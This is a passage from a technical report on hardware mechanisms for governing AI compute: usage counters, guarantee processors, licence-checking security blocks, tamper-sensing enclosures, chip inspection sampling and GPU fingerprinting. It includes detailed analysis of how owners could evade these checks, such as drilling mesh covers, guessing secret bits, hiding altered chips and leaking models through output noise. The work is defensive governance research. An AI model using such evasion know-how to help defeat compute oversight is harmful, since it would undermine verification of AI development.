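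Their more ambitious solution is for the developer to declare each operation, such as one large matrix multiplication, and for the guarantee processor to repeat a random sample. They suggest making this processor about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so that it could repeat roughly one operation in 192. If a developer gave false results for ten operations, the sample would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching at least one. For 1,000 operations, the chance would be 99.5 per cent, provided the developer couldn't predict the sample.

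Repeating declared operations does not reveal undeclared ones, which are the greater concern for a usage count. A developer could honestly declare a small workload while running a second, undeclared one. To detect the second workload, the processor has to monitor every instruction that reaches the accelerator, or show that the declared work accounts for all of the accelerator's time and power. An interlock that carried every instruction could do this, but a NIC probably could not.

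Keeping a record of every declared operation would also be difficult in a large cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of records a second. With 100,000 accelerators working on one model, the combined record would grow by a gigabyte every second, too fast for each guarantee processor to keep its own copy. Their worked example uses a count of operations, which takes much less space.

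### Counting across many accelerators without double counting

Accelerators in a training run pass results back and forth. If each one kept a single total and added the totals of everything it received, it would count the same work repeatedly. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a log with a separate count for every accelerator that could have influenced its data:

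1. Each accelerator starts with its power off for long enough to clear its memory.
2. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the guarantee processor sends the whole log ahead of it.
4. The receiving processor adds any sessions missing from its own log. If both logs list a session, it keeps the higher count.

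The number of operations behind a result is the sum of the counts in its log. When there are two counts for the same session, taking the higher one is correct because a session's count can only rise, so the higher count is more recent and already includes the lower. The table extends an example from Petrie and Aarne with two accelerators, A and B.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B | Total behind the newest result |
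|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A 2,000 | Empty | 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A performs 500 more | A 2,500, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,500 |

With single totals, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 in the third row and reported 5,000.

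During a long transmission, the accelerator may keep computing after it has sent the log. The guarantee processor therefore adds a margin to the count in advance and halts the transmission if the accelerator exceeds that margin. The margins don't build up, because the receiver keeps only the highest count for each session.

The total is an upper limit on the work that went into a result. If an accelerator spends a week on one model and then contributes to another without restarting, the second model's total includes that week. Developers would have to clear their accelerators between projects to avoid inflated counts. Petrie and Aarne note an exception to the upper limit, which is that the count might miss an accelerator's many failed attempts at producing training examples if it never sends them.

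They put the size of the log at about 30 megabytes for a million sources, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange in large, infrequent transfers. But if an accelerator sent 1,000 small messages a second with the full log attached to each, the logs alone would take up 30 gigabytes a second, nearly a third of the capacity of a fast NIC. A practical version would probably send only the changes, or let some processors summarise the counts for a group, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for other reasons.

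### Work hidden in outside data

A developer could defeat the count by saving a partly trained model, restarting the cluster and loading the model as if it were ordinary training data, because the new log would start from zero. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor record a digest of everything that enters from outside. The developer would then need an auditor to confirm that the data was what it appeared to be.

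Petrie and Aarne also propose a delay as an alternative to an audit. The cluster would accept data only if its digest had been on a public record for, say, three months. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run, a developer who wanted to reach 10<sup>27</sup> would need ten runs. They put the total delay at 30 months, but ten runs have only nine waits between them, which makes 27 months. Either delay would be a serious handicap in a fast-moving field, but only a minor one for a state willing to wait.

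The processor could let in small amounts of unexplained data as long as it kept a running total. If the allowance were a gigabyte a day, smuggling in a two-terabyte model would take about five and a half years.

A single compromised guarantee processor could leave its accelerator's work out of the log, or bring in a trained model without recording it. It could also forge messages from other accelerators, because each sender shares one encryption key with all its recipients. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a digest of what they have sent, which would expose forgeries afterwards. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar weakness in limits on cluster size, where a few compromised devices could carry results between clusters meant to be separate.

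### Who can change the rules

Firmware determines what the guarantee processor counts and which claims it signs, so the right to update that firmware is itself a governance setting. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring valid signatures from at least k of n named parties for each update. With five parties and a threshold of three, any three could approve or block an update. Raising the threshold to four would make updates harder to impose, but any two parties could then block one, including an urgent security fix.

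Different changes could need different approval thresholds. A small adjustment to a limit might need a simple majority, while replacing the whole firmware might need more. An update could also change the list of parties who approve changes, so the threshold for that kind of update matters most.

Updates can be optional if the processor only reports use, because each report names the rules it follows. If the processor also enforces limits, an owner could avoid new rules by not installing the update. Each operating licence would therefore specify a minimum firmware version, and a chip with older firmware would stop when its current licence ran out. With three-month licences, an owner could delay a new rule by up to three months.

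Petrie and Aarne also consider a permanent fallback that lets a chip keep running at reduced performance whatever the authorities decide. It would reassure owners who fear a shutdown. But nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback without the owner's cooperation, and a hostile owner would have no reason to cooperate.

### Petrie's security blocks

Petrie's design for off-switches gives up most reporting and concentrates on limiting use. Each of the thousands of security blocks on a chip works independently, in the following cycle:

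1. At power-on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce. Other circuits on the chip collect the nonces, and the owner forwards them to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for each nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit. If the licence is genuine and matches the nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
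5. The block deducts one from the allowance for every operation it permits.
6. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

That logic has to be something the chip can't work without. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that routes data left or right according to its address. The circuits that carry nonces and licences need little protection, because an altered licence fails the signature check. The chip also stores no secret, so imaging its memory would reveal nothing useful.

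The protection comes from the number of blocks. If an attacker can disable one block without damaging the chip 99.9 per cent of the time, disabling 1,000 blocks would succeed on 37 per cent of chips, and disabling 10,000 on about one chip in 22,000. This calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat each block separately. Having many blocks doesn't help if they all have the same logical flaw, or if someone steals the authority's private key. Petrie therefore recommends several kinds of block on each chip.

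The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add glitch detectors and protection against attacks that measure power use. Blocks three times as large would still use 1.5 per cent of the chip's transistors. Petrie acknowledges that fitting the blocks among the chip's other circuits could complicate the layout.

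### Keeping old licences from working twice

A licence works only with the nonce for which the authority issued it, so an old licence is useless unless a nonce repeats. Petrie estimates the risk of a repeat by assuming 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day for five years. He gives the total as 36 trillion licences, but those numbers multiply to 3.65 trillion, and his figure would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. With 2<sup>128</sup> possible nonces, the chance that a new one matches the nonce of any earlier licence is about 10<sup>−26</sup> for 3.65 trillion licences and 10<sup>−25</sup> for 36 trillion, so his conclusion holds either way.

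Poor randomness is a more realistic danger. If a fault or deliberate interference left a generator with only 20 unpredictable bits, it could produce only about a million different nonces. Nonces would soon repeat, and old licences would work again. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, and also describes a block that doesn't need any.

That block builds each nonce from its own unique number and its count of used licences, which it stores using one antifuse bit per licence. Petrie allows 2,000 bits, and daily licences for five years would use 1,825 of them. The remaining 175 have to cover restarts, because the allowance returns to zero at every power-on and each restart therefore uses up another licence. A chip that restarted more than about once every ten days would run out of bits before the five years ended, and the block could then never accept a new licence.

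If an attacker disabled the external voltage supply that burns the antifuses, the count would stay the same, the nonce would repeat, and the owner could reuse the licence indefinitely. The block can prevent this by burning the bit and reading it back before increasing the allowance. A failed supply would then stop the chip, which is safer for the regulator but gives a saboteur another way to disable the chip. Several blocks would probably share one supply, so one fault could affect them all, which weakens the main advantage of the design.

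Petrie adds other kinds of block in case someone finds a way to forge signatures, perhaps with a quantum computer. One uses AES encryption with a secret key. He gives the area of a protected AES circuit as 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre process. This is almost certainly an error, because that area would hold only a few dozen gates and even very compact AES circuits need thousands.

Another kind uses no cryptography. The manufacturer programs 10,000 random antifuse bits into the block and gives the authority a copy. Each nonce specifies 50 of those bits, and the licence must contain them. Every licence reveals some of these secret bits to the owner, so Petrie proposes monthly licences and allows for 100 of them over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An owner who knew half the bits would have to guess about 25 bits of a new licence, which would take up to 2<sup>25</sup>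 attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

That estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Some nonces require fewer than 25 unknown bits, and those are much easier to guess. If the nonce changed after every attempt, the average chance of success would be 0.75<sup>50</sup>, or 1 in 1.8 million, so guessing would take about three weeks on average at one attempt per second. On the other hand, randomly chosen bits would overlap between licences, so 100 licences would reveal about 3,900 bits instead of 5,000, and the average wait would be about two years. Doubling both the length of the secret and the number of bits per licence would make guessing impractical, with an average wait of about 100,000 years even if half the secret was known. But this block does store a secret, so an attacker could try to read it directly.

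### A limit is not a record

A usage allowance limits what a chip can do but leaves no record of what it did. The block loses its allowance at power-off and does not report how much of a licence the chip used. The authority knows only how many licences it issued, which gives an upper limit on use. For example, a licence for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles allows an H100 to perform up to about 10<sup>21</sup> eight-bit operations, but the chip might have been waiting for data during those cycles.

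Petrie mentions as future work that each block could sign a statement about the operations it had permitted. Each block would then need a private key, so the chip would again contain secrets worth stealing. The statements would also be hard to combine into a total. A block that controls a data switch counts packets, and a block that controls an adder counts additions, so neither count shows how much computing went into a model.

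| | Adapted performance counters | Guarantee processor | Security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single points of failure | Firmware and the maker's signing key | The processor, its enclosure and the keys for updates | The licence-signing key, or a flaw common to all blocks |
| Added circuits | Little or none | One processor, plus encryption circuits | About 0.5% of transistors for 10,000 blocks |
| Effect on speed | Probably small | Unmeasured, and greatest if all traffic passes through it | Unmeasured, and dependent on layout |
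| What it can report | Activity on one chip | Operations behind a result, data used and cluster layout | Nothing yet, though the authority knows how many licences it issued |

Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for international verification. Security blocks could support either design, because a regulator can refuse a licence to a chip whose reports are missing or suspicious. An attacker would then have to falsify the report or defeat thousands of blocks. Falsifying the report would usually be easier, so the blocks would mainly deter owners from withholding reports.

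### How soon the designs could be ready

Ansari rates on-chip metering, guarantee processors and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari based the rating on a review of published work, not on building or testing a meter, and chose the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. Petrie and Aarne do mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures electrical power from outside the accelerator and is far from the full design.

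Published timetables are also expert judgements. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development. According to Ansari, CNAS allows another four years until enough chips have the new hardware, which makes the total five and a half to eight years. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for a guarantee processor built into the accelerator. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs, which they call a rough estimate, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones in frontier AI development. The second range is based on past sales of Nvidia chips and would lengthen if sales grew more slowly.

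Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if guarantee processors prove easy to add to existing accelerators. Their figures for the work add up to roughly 50 to 80 person-years, excluding the enclosure. Two of the largest items are designing the processor and developing a way to describe and check workloads. In April 2025 they set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, so that the hardware could go into the data centres planned for the second half of the decade. A year later, Ansari still found no working prototype of on-chip metering.

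## Enclosures, tamper evidence and inspection

The attacks on the RP2350 all required physical access to the chip. A secure enclosure is a housing that detects intrusion, so that an attacker can't reach the chip without setting off a response or leaving evidence.

An enclosure puts one barrier around all the parts inside. The alternative is to harden each part separately, but Obermaier and Immler (2018) point out in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that protection built into chips is slow and expensive to develop, so it varies from chip to chip and some chips have none. An enclosure might also suit accelerators already on sale, because the chipmaker wouldn't have to change the silicon.

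In the flexHEG proposal, each enclosure would hold one or more AI chips, their memory and the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries ranging from a single chip to a server tray, a rack or a whole data centre. None of these would protect against flawed firmware, a stolen licence key or a back door added before sealing.

### Battery-powered meshes

Enclosures have protected cryptographic hardware for decades. IBM wraps its 4765 coprocessor, a plug-in card that stores keys for servers, in a polymer envelope printed with conductive tracks. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues describe the envelope in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. The tracks wind back and forth on four layers and are at most 300 micrometres apart on the most sensitive one. A circuit constantly measures their resistance and erases the keys if a drill cuts a track. Opaque resin surrounds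 the envelope, the track layout differs from device to device, and sensors inside detect light.

HP's Atalla module is simpler. It has two covers fastened tightly together, with tracks a millimetre wide and a millimetre apart, and prying the covers open breaks electrical contacts. Both modules still reached level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, so a top rating doesn't show which of two enclosures is harder to break. An attacker may still be able to make a hole in a certified enclosure, because evaluators may score the effort needed for a complete attack and pass the device if that effort is high enough.

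Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale in April 2025 with the highest FIPS rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but their makers publish little about how the protection works. Researchers extracted a key from an older IBM coprocessor, the 4758, by exploiting its software interface without opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into even the best current enclosures.

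The monitoring circuit needs a battery whenever the device has no other power, including during shipping. Heat and vibration in transit can cause false alarms, so manufacturers typically send these devices by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost and the owner can no longer be sure the device is intact. Obermaier and Immler add that a circuit designed to save battery power can't easily make sensitive measurements.

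### Using the enclosure as a fingerprint

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is an object whose small manufacturing variations act as a fingerprint. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *B-TREPID* to build an envelope that needs no battery. When the device starts, a circuit inside checks the envelope's electrodes for breaks and short circuits. It then measures their capacitances, which differ slightly from one envelope to the next, and calculates a key from them. The key decrypts and authenticates the device's firmware. If someone drills through the envelope while the power is off, the capacitances change and the device can't recover the key.

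The researchers made and measured a set of these envelopes, then developed a cover made from ordinary flexible circuit boards, which many factories can produce. They measured 115 covers and drilled into several. Each cover provides 128 measurements for the key, and the more of these measurements an attack changes, the more of the key the attacker has to guess.

| Attack on the cover | Measurements changed | Part of the key left to guess |
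|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | About 80 bits |
| 5 mm hole, cut electrodes reconnected | 18 | About 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, cut electrodes reconnected | 8 | About 28 bits |

Guessing 28 bits takes up to 270 million tries, which is easy for a computer. Immler and colleagues acknowledge that even 62 bits is no longer considered out of reach. However, a separate check on the cover's overall capacitance would have raised an alarm in all three cases. The researchers also doubt that an attacker could do anything useful through a single 0.3-millimetre hole.

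The designers ran these tests themselves and made some of them easier for the attacker. Before the 5-millimetre attack, they opened the target chip's package and reconnected some electrodes from inside the cover. However, they studied only holes at least 0.3 millimetres wide. They learned nothing useful about the key from X-ray images of the mesh, but they did not test every way of reading the electrodes from outside.

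In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated that, in one practical scenario, such an enclosure needs at least 459 measurements for 128-bit security if each can have eight values. The cover had only 128 measurements, though its designers distinguished 40 values in each rather than eight. They also proved that earlier error-correction schemes could not reach the required security without leaking part of the secret through the correction data stored with the device.

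Error correction is necessary because temperature, humidity and age also change the capacitances. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes the difficulty of tolerating these changes without also tolerating those an attacker causes. Allowing for environmental changes reduced the information in each measurement of the cover from 5.2 bits to about 4.2.

Designers typically aim for no more than one failed key recovery in a million, or even in a billion. If 10,000 enclosures each restarted once a day, a one-in-a-million rate would mean about four failures a year, and a one-in-a-billion rate would mean about one every 270 years.

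### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

The right response to an intrusion depends on what the enclosure protects. To keep model weights secret, the enclosure should erase the data and keys. To stop an owner from running the accelerator without restrictions, it has to disable the accelerator permanently before the intruder can reach the circuits that enforce the rules.

Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways an enclosure could disable a chip after detecting tampering. Capacitors, which a manufacturer could add to existing accelerators, could store enough charge to burn out critical circuits. A new chip could have thousands or millions of antifuses spread through it and would stop working if the enclosure programmed them. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive material that would destroy parts of the chip with intense heat.

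A fingerprint enclosure alone isn't enough for this purpose. Petrie and Aarne estimate that calculating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Losing the key stops the accelerator only if the attacker has no other copy of the firmware. An enclosure that must destroy the chip even when unplugged needs always-on sensors and stored energy, so it has the same drawbacks as one that uses batteries.

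False alarms would be expensive if each one destroyed a $30,000 accelerator. If each of 10,000 enclosures had a false alarm every ten years, the owner would lose $30 million a year. Limiting losses to 1 per cent of the accelerators over five years would require no more than one false alarm per enclosure every 500 years. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms as a design goal but don't give a target rate. They also suggest several independent sensors, any of which could trigger the response, so that disabling one wouldn't defeat the enclosure. But ten such sensors would cause about ten times as many false alarms as one.

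Erasing the keys would be a milder response, because the manufacturer could inspect the accelerator and issue new keys. This would be enough for usage reports, since an accelerator can't sign them without its key. But it would be too weak for enforcement if the attacker could get the accelerator running again without the original keys.

### Cooling, power and data

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and fast connections between chips as obstacles to enclosing AI hardware, because heat and data both have to cross the enclosure's boundary. Nvidia's B200 accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat. IBM's 4765 is rated for surroundings of only 10 to 35 °C, and Immler and colleagues had no heatsink under the covers they drilled.

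Petrie and Aarne propose several ways to let the heat out:

- The enclosure wall could run between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well.
- Air could flow through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool. A radio sensor would detect changes to the foam's shape, although tests of one radio-based prototype have so far used only metal probes.
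- Pipes could carry liquid coolant through the wall.
- Coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Water that warms by 10 degrees while absorbing 1,200 watts has to flow at about 1.7 litres a minute, which takes a pipe about 4 millimetres wide at two metres a second. Immler and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need a single hole of 3 to 6 millimetres to open a chip's package through their cover, so an unprotected coolant pipe would provide an opening of about the right size. The closed loop avoids this but needs an extra heat exchanger in every enclosure.

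An attacker can also disturb the power supply before it enters the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for voltage disturbances, but results from the RP2350's glitch detectors show that such sensors can miss some of them.

Data leaving the enclosure has to be encrypted, so a larger enclosure can reduce the amount of encryption needed. If the enclosure surrounds only the accelerator and its memory, all traffic to neighbouring accelerators has to be encrypted, but traffic within a group of accelerators can stay unencrypted if the enclosure surrounds the whole group.

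### Repairs

Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open a sealed enclosure, but accelerators break down. In Meta's Llama 3 training run, confirmed hardware problems caused at most about one interruption for every 6.5 years of GPU operation. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have an interruption about every 33 days.

Not every interruption needs a repair. If one in five did, technicians would have to open a 72-GPU rack about every five and a half months, but a four-GPU tray only about once every eight years. Smaller enclosures therefore need to be opened less often, but they take longer to design because they have to fit the accelerators more closely.

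The designers propose putting spare accelerators in large enclosures, much as solid-state drives include spare memory. If each repair in this example was for one failed GPU, a rack would need about 11 spares to last five years, or 15 per cent more GPUs. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. Spares would thus be affordable only with strong political backing, unless repairs were much rarer. Spares would also be harder to use in networks such as Google's, where accelerators form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between others.

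If technicians do open an enclosure, the repair could disguise tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest strict access procedures. For example, an inspector could watch the work and reseal the enclosure, but a large operator would need an inspector available almost constantly. At the repair rate above, technicians at a site with 139 racks, enough for 10,000 GPUs, would open nearly one enclosure a day.

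### When evidence is enough

Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for verification, but they want the enclosure to respond during the attack when the goal is enforcement against an owner who no longer cares about being caught. A remote authority couldn't rely on withholding the next licence from a tampered chip, because the tampering might have removed the licence check.

Ansari also relies on tamper evidence to protect against states. Data centres already have cameras, and inspectors could add seals like those used on nuclear material. Some Cold War seals were reportedly defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

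O'Gara and colleagues are less confident in inspections because there are limits to how thoroughly inspectors can check. They would prefer hardware that prevents tampering, which would reduce the need to trust everyone who can reach the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that existing tamper-evident and tamper-proof products may not be good enough for high-stakes treaties. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software follows its specification, but physical defences are much harder to verify this way.

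Tamper evidence works if inspectors can find the chip, the owner lets them in, and they recognise signs of tampering. Seals on declared chips do not help inspectors find an undeclared data centre or a stockpile of chips made without the protection. An owner who refuses entry may be hiding something, but other governments must then decide how to respond without proof.

Inspectors also find evidence of tampering only after it has happened. A state might accept being caught after six months if by then it could have finished a training run and copied the model elsewhere. Tamper evidence deters such a state only if inspections are frequent.

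A fingerprint enclosure could shorten the delay. If opening it destroys the key that signs usage reports, the chip can no longer send a signed "all OK" signal, and inspectors can investigate as soon as one fails to arrive.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a fraction p of the chips has been altered and inspectors recognise a fraction r of alterations, the chance of finding at least one altered chip in a random sample of n is about 1 − (1 − pr)<sup>n</sup>. With 1 per cent of chips altered and every alteration recognised, inspecting 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance. If inspectors recognise only half the alterations, the chance falls to 78 per cent, and they have to inspect about 600 chips to bring it back to 95 per cent.

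The number depends mainly on how many chips the cheater needs. For a data centre with 10,000 chips, these are the inspections needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one alteration:

| Altered chips | Every alteration recognised | Half recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14 | 29 |
| 100 | About 300 | About 600 |
| 10 | About 2,600 | About 5,200 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible |

Sampling is therefore a good way to detect someone who alters 2,000 chips for a secret training run, but not someone who opens one chip to copy its signing key.

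The calculation for the case where inspectors recognise half of the alterations assumes that each alteration has a separate 50 per cent chance of being noticed. That might be true if technicians leave scratches only some of the time. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that the attacker has found a method that leaves no visible trace, inspecting 600 chips, or even all 10,000, gives at most a 50 per cent chance of discovery. Inspectors would gain more from a second kind of check, such as comparing an enclosure's electrical measurements with the factory's records, than from looking at more seals.

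Inspecting more chips also produces more mistaken findings. If one untouched chip in 1,000 looks altered because of a damaged seal or rough handling, a sample of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one such chip, and a sample of 600 has a 45 per cent chance. Inspectors would need to test suspicious chips more thoroughly before accusing anyone.

At half an hour per chip, 300 inspections would take one person nearly four working weeks. Spreading them over a year would mean 25 a month. If 1 per cent of chips were altered, each month's inspections would have a 22 per cent chance of finding an alteration, and the first discovery would come after about four months on average.

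Larger enclosures reduce the number of inspections, but inspectors have to check a larger share of the site. An owner who wanted 100 altered GPUs could get them by opening two racks of 72. To have a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one of those two, inspectors would have to examine 108 of the 139 racks.

### When the owner chooses the chips

If the owner chooses which chips inspectors see, the formula no longer applies. An owner with 100 altered chips out of 10,000 can show inspectors 300 unaltered chips, or all 9,900, and they will find nothing. Inspectors therefore have to pick serial numbers at random from a complete list, and the owner should learn the selection too late to replace or repair anything. Inspectors also need proof that each chip is the one they asked for. Having the chip sign a fresh nonce would help, unless the owner has copied the requested chip's key into another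 chip.

An owner can also influence the sample by reporting altered chips as lost. Suppose the rules excuse up to 50 missing chips out of 10,000. An owner with 100 altered chips reports 50 of them missing, and the inspectors choose 300 from the rest. Their chance of finding an alteration falls from 95 to 78 per cent, even if they recognise every altered chip they examine. If the owner has altered only 50 chips, the chance falls to zero because all of them can be reported missing.

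One remedy is to count every missing chip as altered unless the owner can produce its remains. This would be harsh on honest owners whose chips were stolen, but a generous allowance for losses would help cheats more than honest owners. Chips sent for repair need similar treatment, since an owner could keep altered chips in a repair queue until the inspectors had left.

### Prototypes and tests

No one appears to have published a prototype of a secure enclosure around a working AI accelerator, or an independent attack test of one from 2025 or 2026. Maringer and Hiller's 2025 results are theoretical. The closest public tests were of the covers, which protected a circuit board without a high-power accelerator.

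Petrie and Aarne propose starting with a tamper-evident enclosure that operators could add to existing data centres within one to three years. They estimate that adapting seals, locks, cameras and similar methods would take two to ten person-years, and they want outside experts to attack the result under realistic conditions. They suggest that a separate project, perhaps led by governments with access to classified research on hardware security, develop an enclosure that can respond to an open attack by a state.

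## What GPUs in service can report, and what law asks of them

Data centres run millions of GPUs that have no guarantee processor, security blocks or sealed enclosure. Anyone checking what these GPUs are doing must rely on measurements the GPUs can already make, or on other evidence, such as the data centre's network traffic.

### Timing a GPU's answers

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests whether a verifier can tell how busy a GPU is without trusting the GPU, its firmware or the server around it. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long the GPU took. If the GPU is also running something else, the two jobs compete for the same circuits or memory, and the answer arrives late.

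The researchers built four puzzles:

- A search by trial and error for an input whose hash falls below a target, which occupies many of the GPU's cores and some of its memory.
- A chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so extra cores can't shorten it.
- Large matrix multiplications, which occupy the tensor units.
- A memory test, in which the GPU has to keep a large block of random data in its own fast memory and calculate a hash from it on request.

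They tested the first two on a T4, a small, older Nvidia GPU, and the other two on an H100. Language models running at the same time delayed the answers. The chain of calculations was sensitive to work on the general-purpose cores, and the matrix puzzle was sensitive to work on the tensor units, so using both might expose a usage report that left out one kind of work.

The memory test gave the clearest result. The data took up 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. When the researchers moved it to the server's memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, more than a message usually takes to cross the world and return. A language model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit beside the data and pushed part of it out, which caused a visible delay. The test would therefore detect a GPU that was reported as idle while holding a model of that size.

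An honest owner would have to give up three quarters of the GPU's memory, so the test best suits GPUs that are supposed to be idle or running small models. The other puzzles run continuously, which uses power and slows down legitimate work.

The memory test runs at random intervals of up to two minutes. If an owner used the memory for ten seconds after every test and then restored the data, each test would have about an 8 per cent chance of catching this. Over 30 tests, which take about half an hour, the chance of discovery would be 93 per cent. The researchers saw no practical advantage in other ways of choosing the interval. But exponentially distributed intervals with the same average would raise the chance per test to 15 per cent, because the owner would no longer be safest just after a test.

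The study doesn't set a threshold for a suspicious delay or measure how often the tests would be wrong. A different GPU could also solve the puzzles. The researchers suggest using small rounding differences to detect a GPU of another model, but they accept that one H100 could substitute for another, so an owner could train on one and solve the puzzles on a spare. If the verifier gave every GPU different data, each spare could substitute for only one busy GPU, because two 60-gigabyte blocks don't fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

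### Telling one GPU from another

Identifying the individual GPU would prevent this substitution, but GPUs normally identify themselves with a private key, which an attacker with physical access might copy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying GPUs by small manufacturing differences instead, much as fingerprint enclosures use differences in capacitance.

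Before sale, the maker would run a program on each GPU with many different random seeds and record the results. The program makes the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it depends on the seed and the individual chip. After the sale, a verifier would send a seed it had not used before, compare the result with the maker's record and measure how long the reply took.

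Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs of each. They used eight runs as the record and tried to match the other two against it. They identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the two-run result extends down to 98.5 per cent.

This is a good result for a first experiment, but 24 GPUs make only 276 pairs. If one pair in 1,000 were similar enough to confuse the test, a sample of this size would have a 76 per cent chance of containing no such pair. Tee and Happel still need to show that the fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use, and that an attacker can't simulate them.

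The program takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a problem for location checks. An owner who made it run 1 per cent faster, for example by raising the clock speed, would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel an extra 4,350 kilometres and back. The verifier could time a short signed reply separately, but the location check would then depend on the key again.

Each seed works only once, so daily checks for five years would need 1,825 seeds. Recording eight runs of each seed, as in the experiment, would occupy each GPU for nearly 12 hours before sale. Recording enough seeds for weekly checks would take less than two hours.

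If further work solves these problems, fingerprints could expose an owner who moved a GPU to China and left a decoy GPU in Malaysia with a copy of its key. They would not show what either GPU was computing.

### Evidence from outside the chip

Work done for customers leaves a record in the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a gateway that would record all of it. The gateway would work as follows:

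1. It overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers to which the owner and the verifier both contribute.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
3. It calculates a digest of the contents and sends only the digest to the verifier. Optical splitters give the owner a copy, which shows that nothing else is going out.
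4. The verifier later picks some of the digests, and the owner delivers the matching data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the same output.

The owner has to store the data until then. A single 100-gigabit link at full capacity would produce about a petabyte a day, though Cankaya and colleagues expect the storage to cost little compared with the data centre.

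If a cluster was reported idle, the traffic record could show that it was answering customers. The record could not be used to count the operations in a secret training run, because training needn't send anything outside. The gateway is meant to stop the trained model from leaving.

It might not succeed, because a model's ordinary answers could contain hidden data. Rerunning the work doesn't always reproduce an answer exactly, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these differences could hide about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per GPU per second could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the owner controls every answer. If exact reruns reduced the leak a hundredfold, sending out the model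 would take about 230 days.

The owner could leak much less by faking hardware failures. Choosing where to break off each answer would send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1,000 bits a day at the normal failure rate for such a cluster. That is enough for several cryptographic keys but far too little for a model.

Nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of one 100-gigabit link. However, Cankaya and colleagues point to existing equipment that performs similar tasks at the necessary speed. The design also depends on inspectors confirming that the data centre has no hidden connection.

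Published models can also contain evidence of which chips trained them. Training begins by filling a model with pseudo-random numbers, and the GPU divides this job among its processing units. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 units and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so the pattern of numbers depends on the chip family. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* reports that the research group UnemploymentLabs found patterns matching Blackwell chips in several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4.

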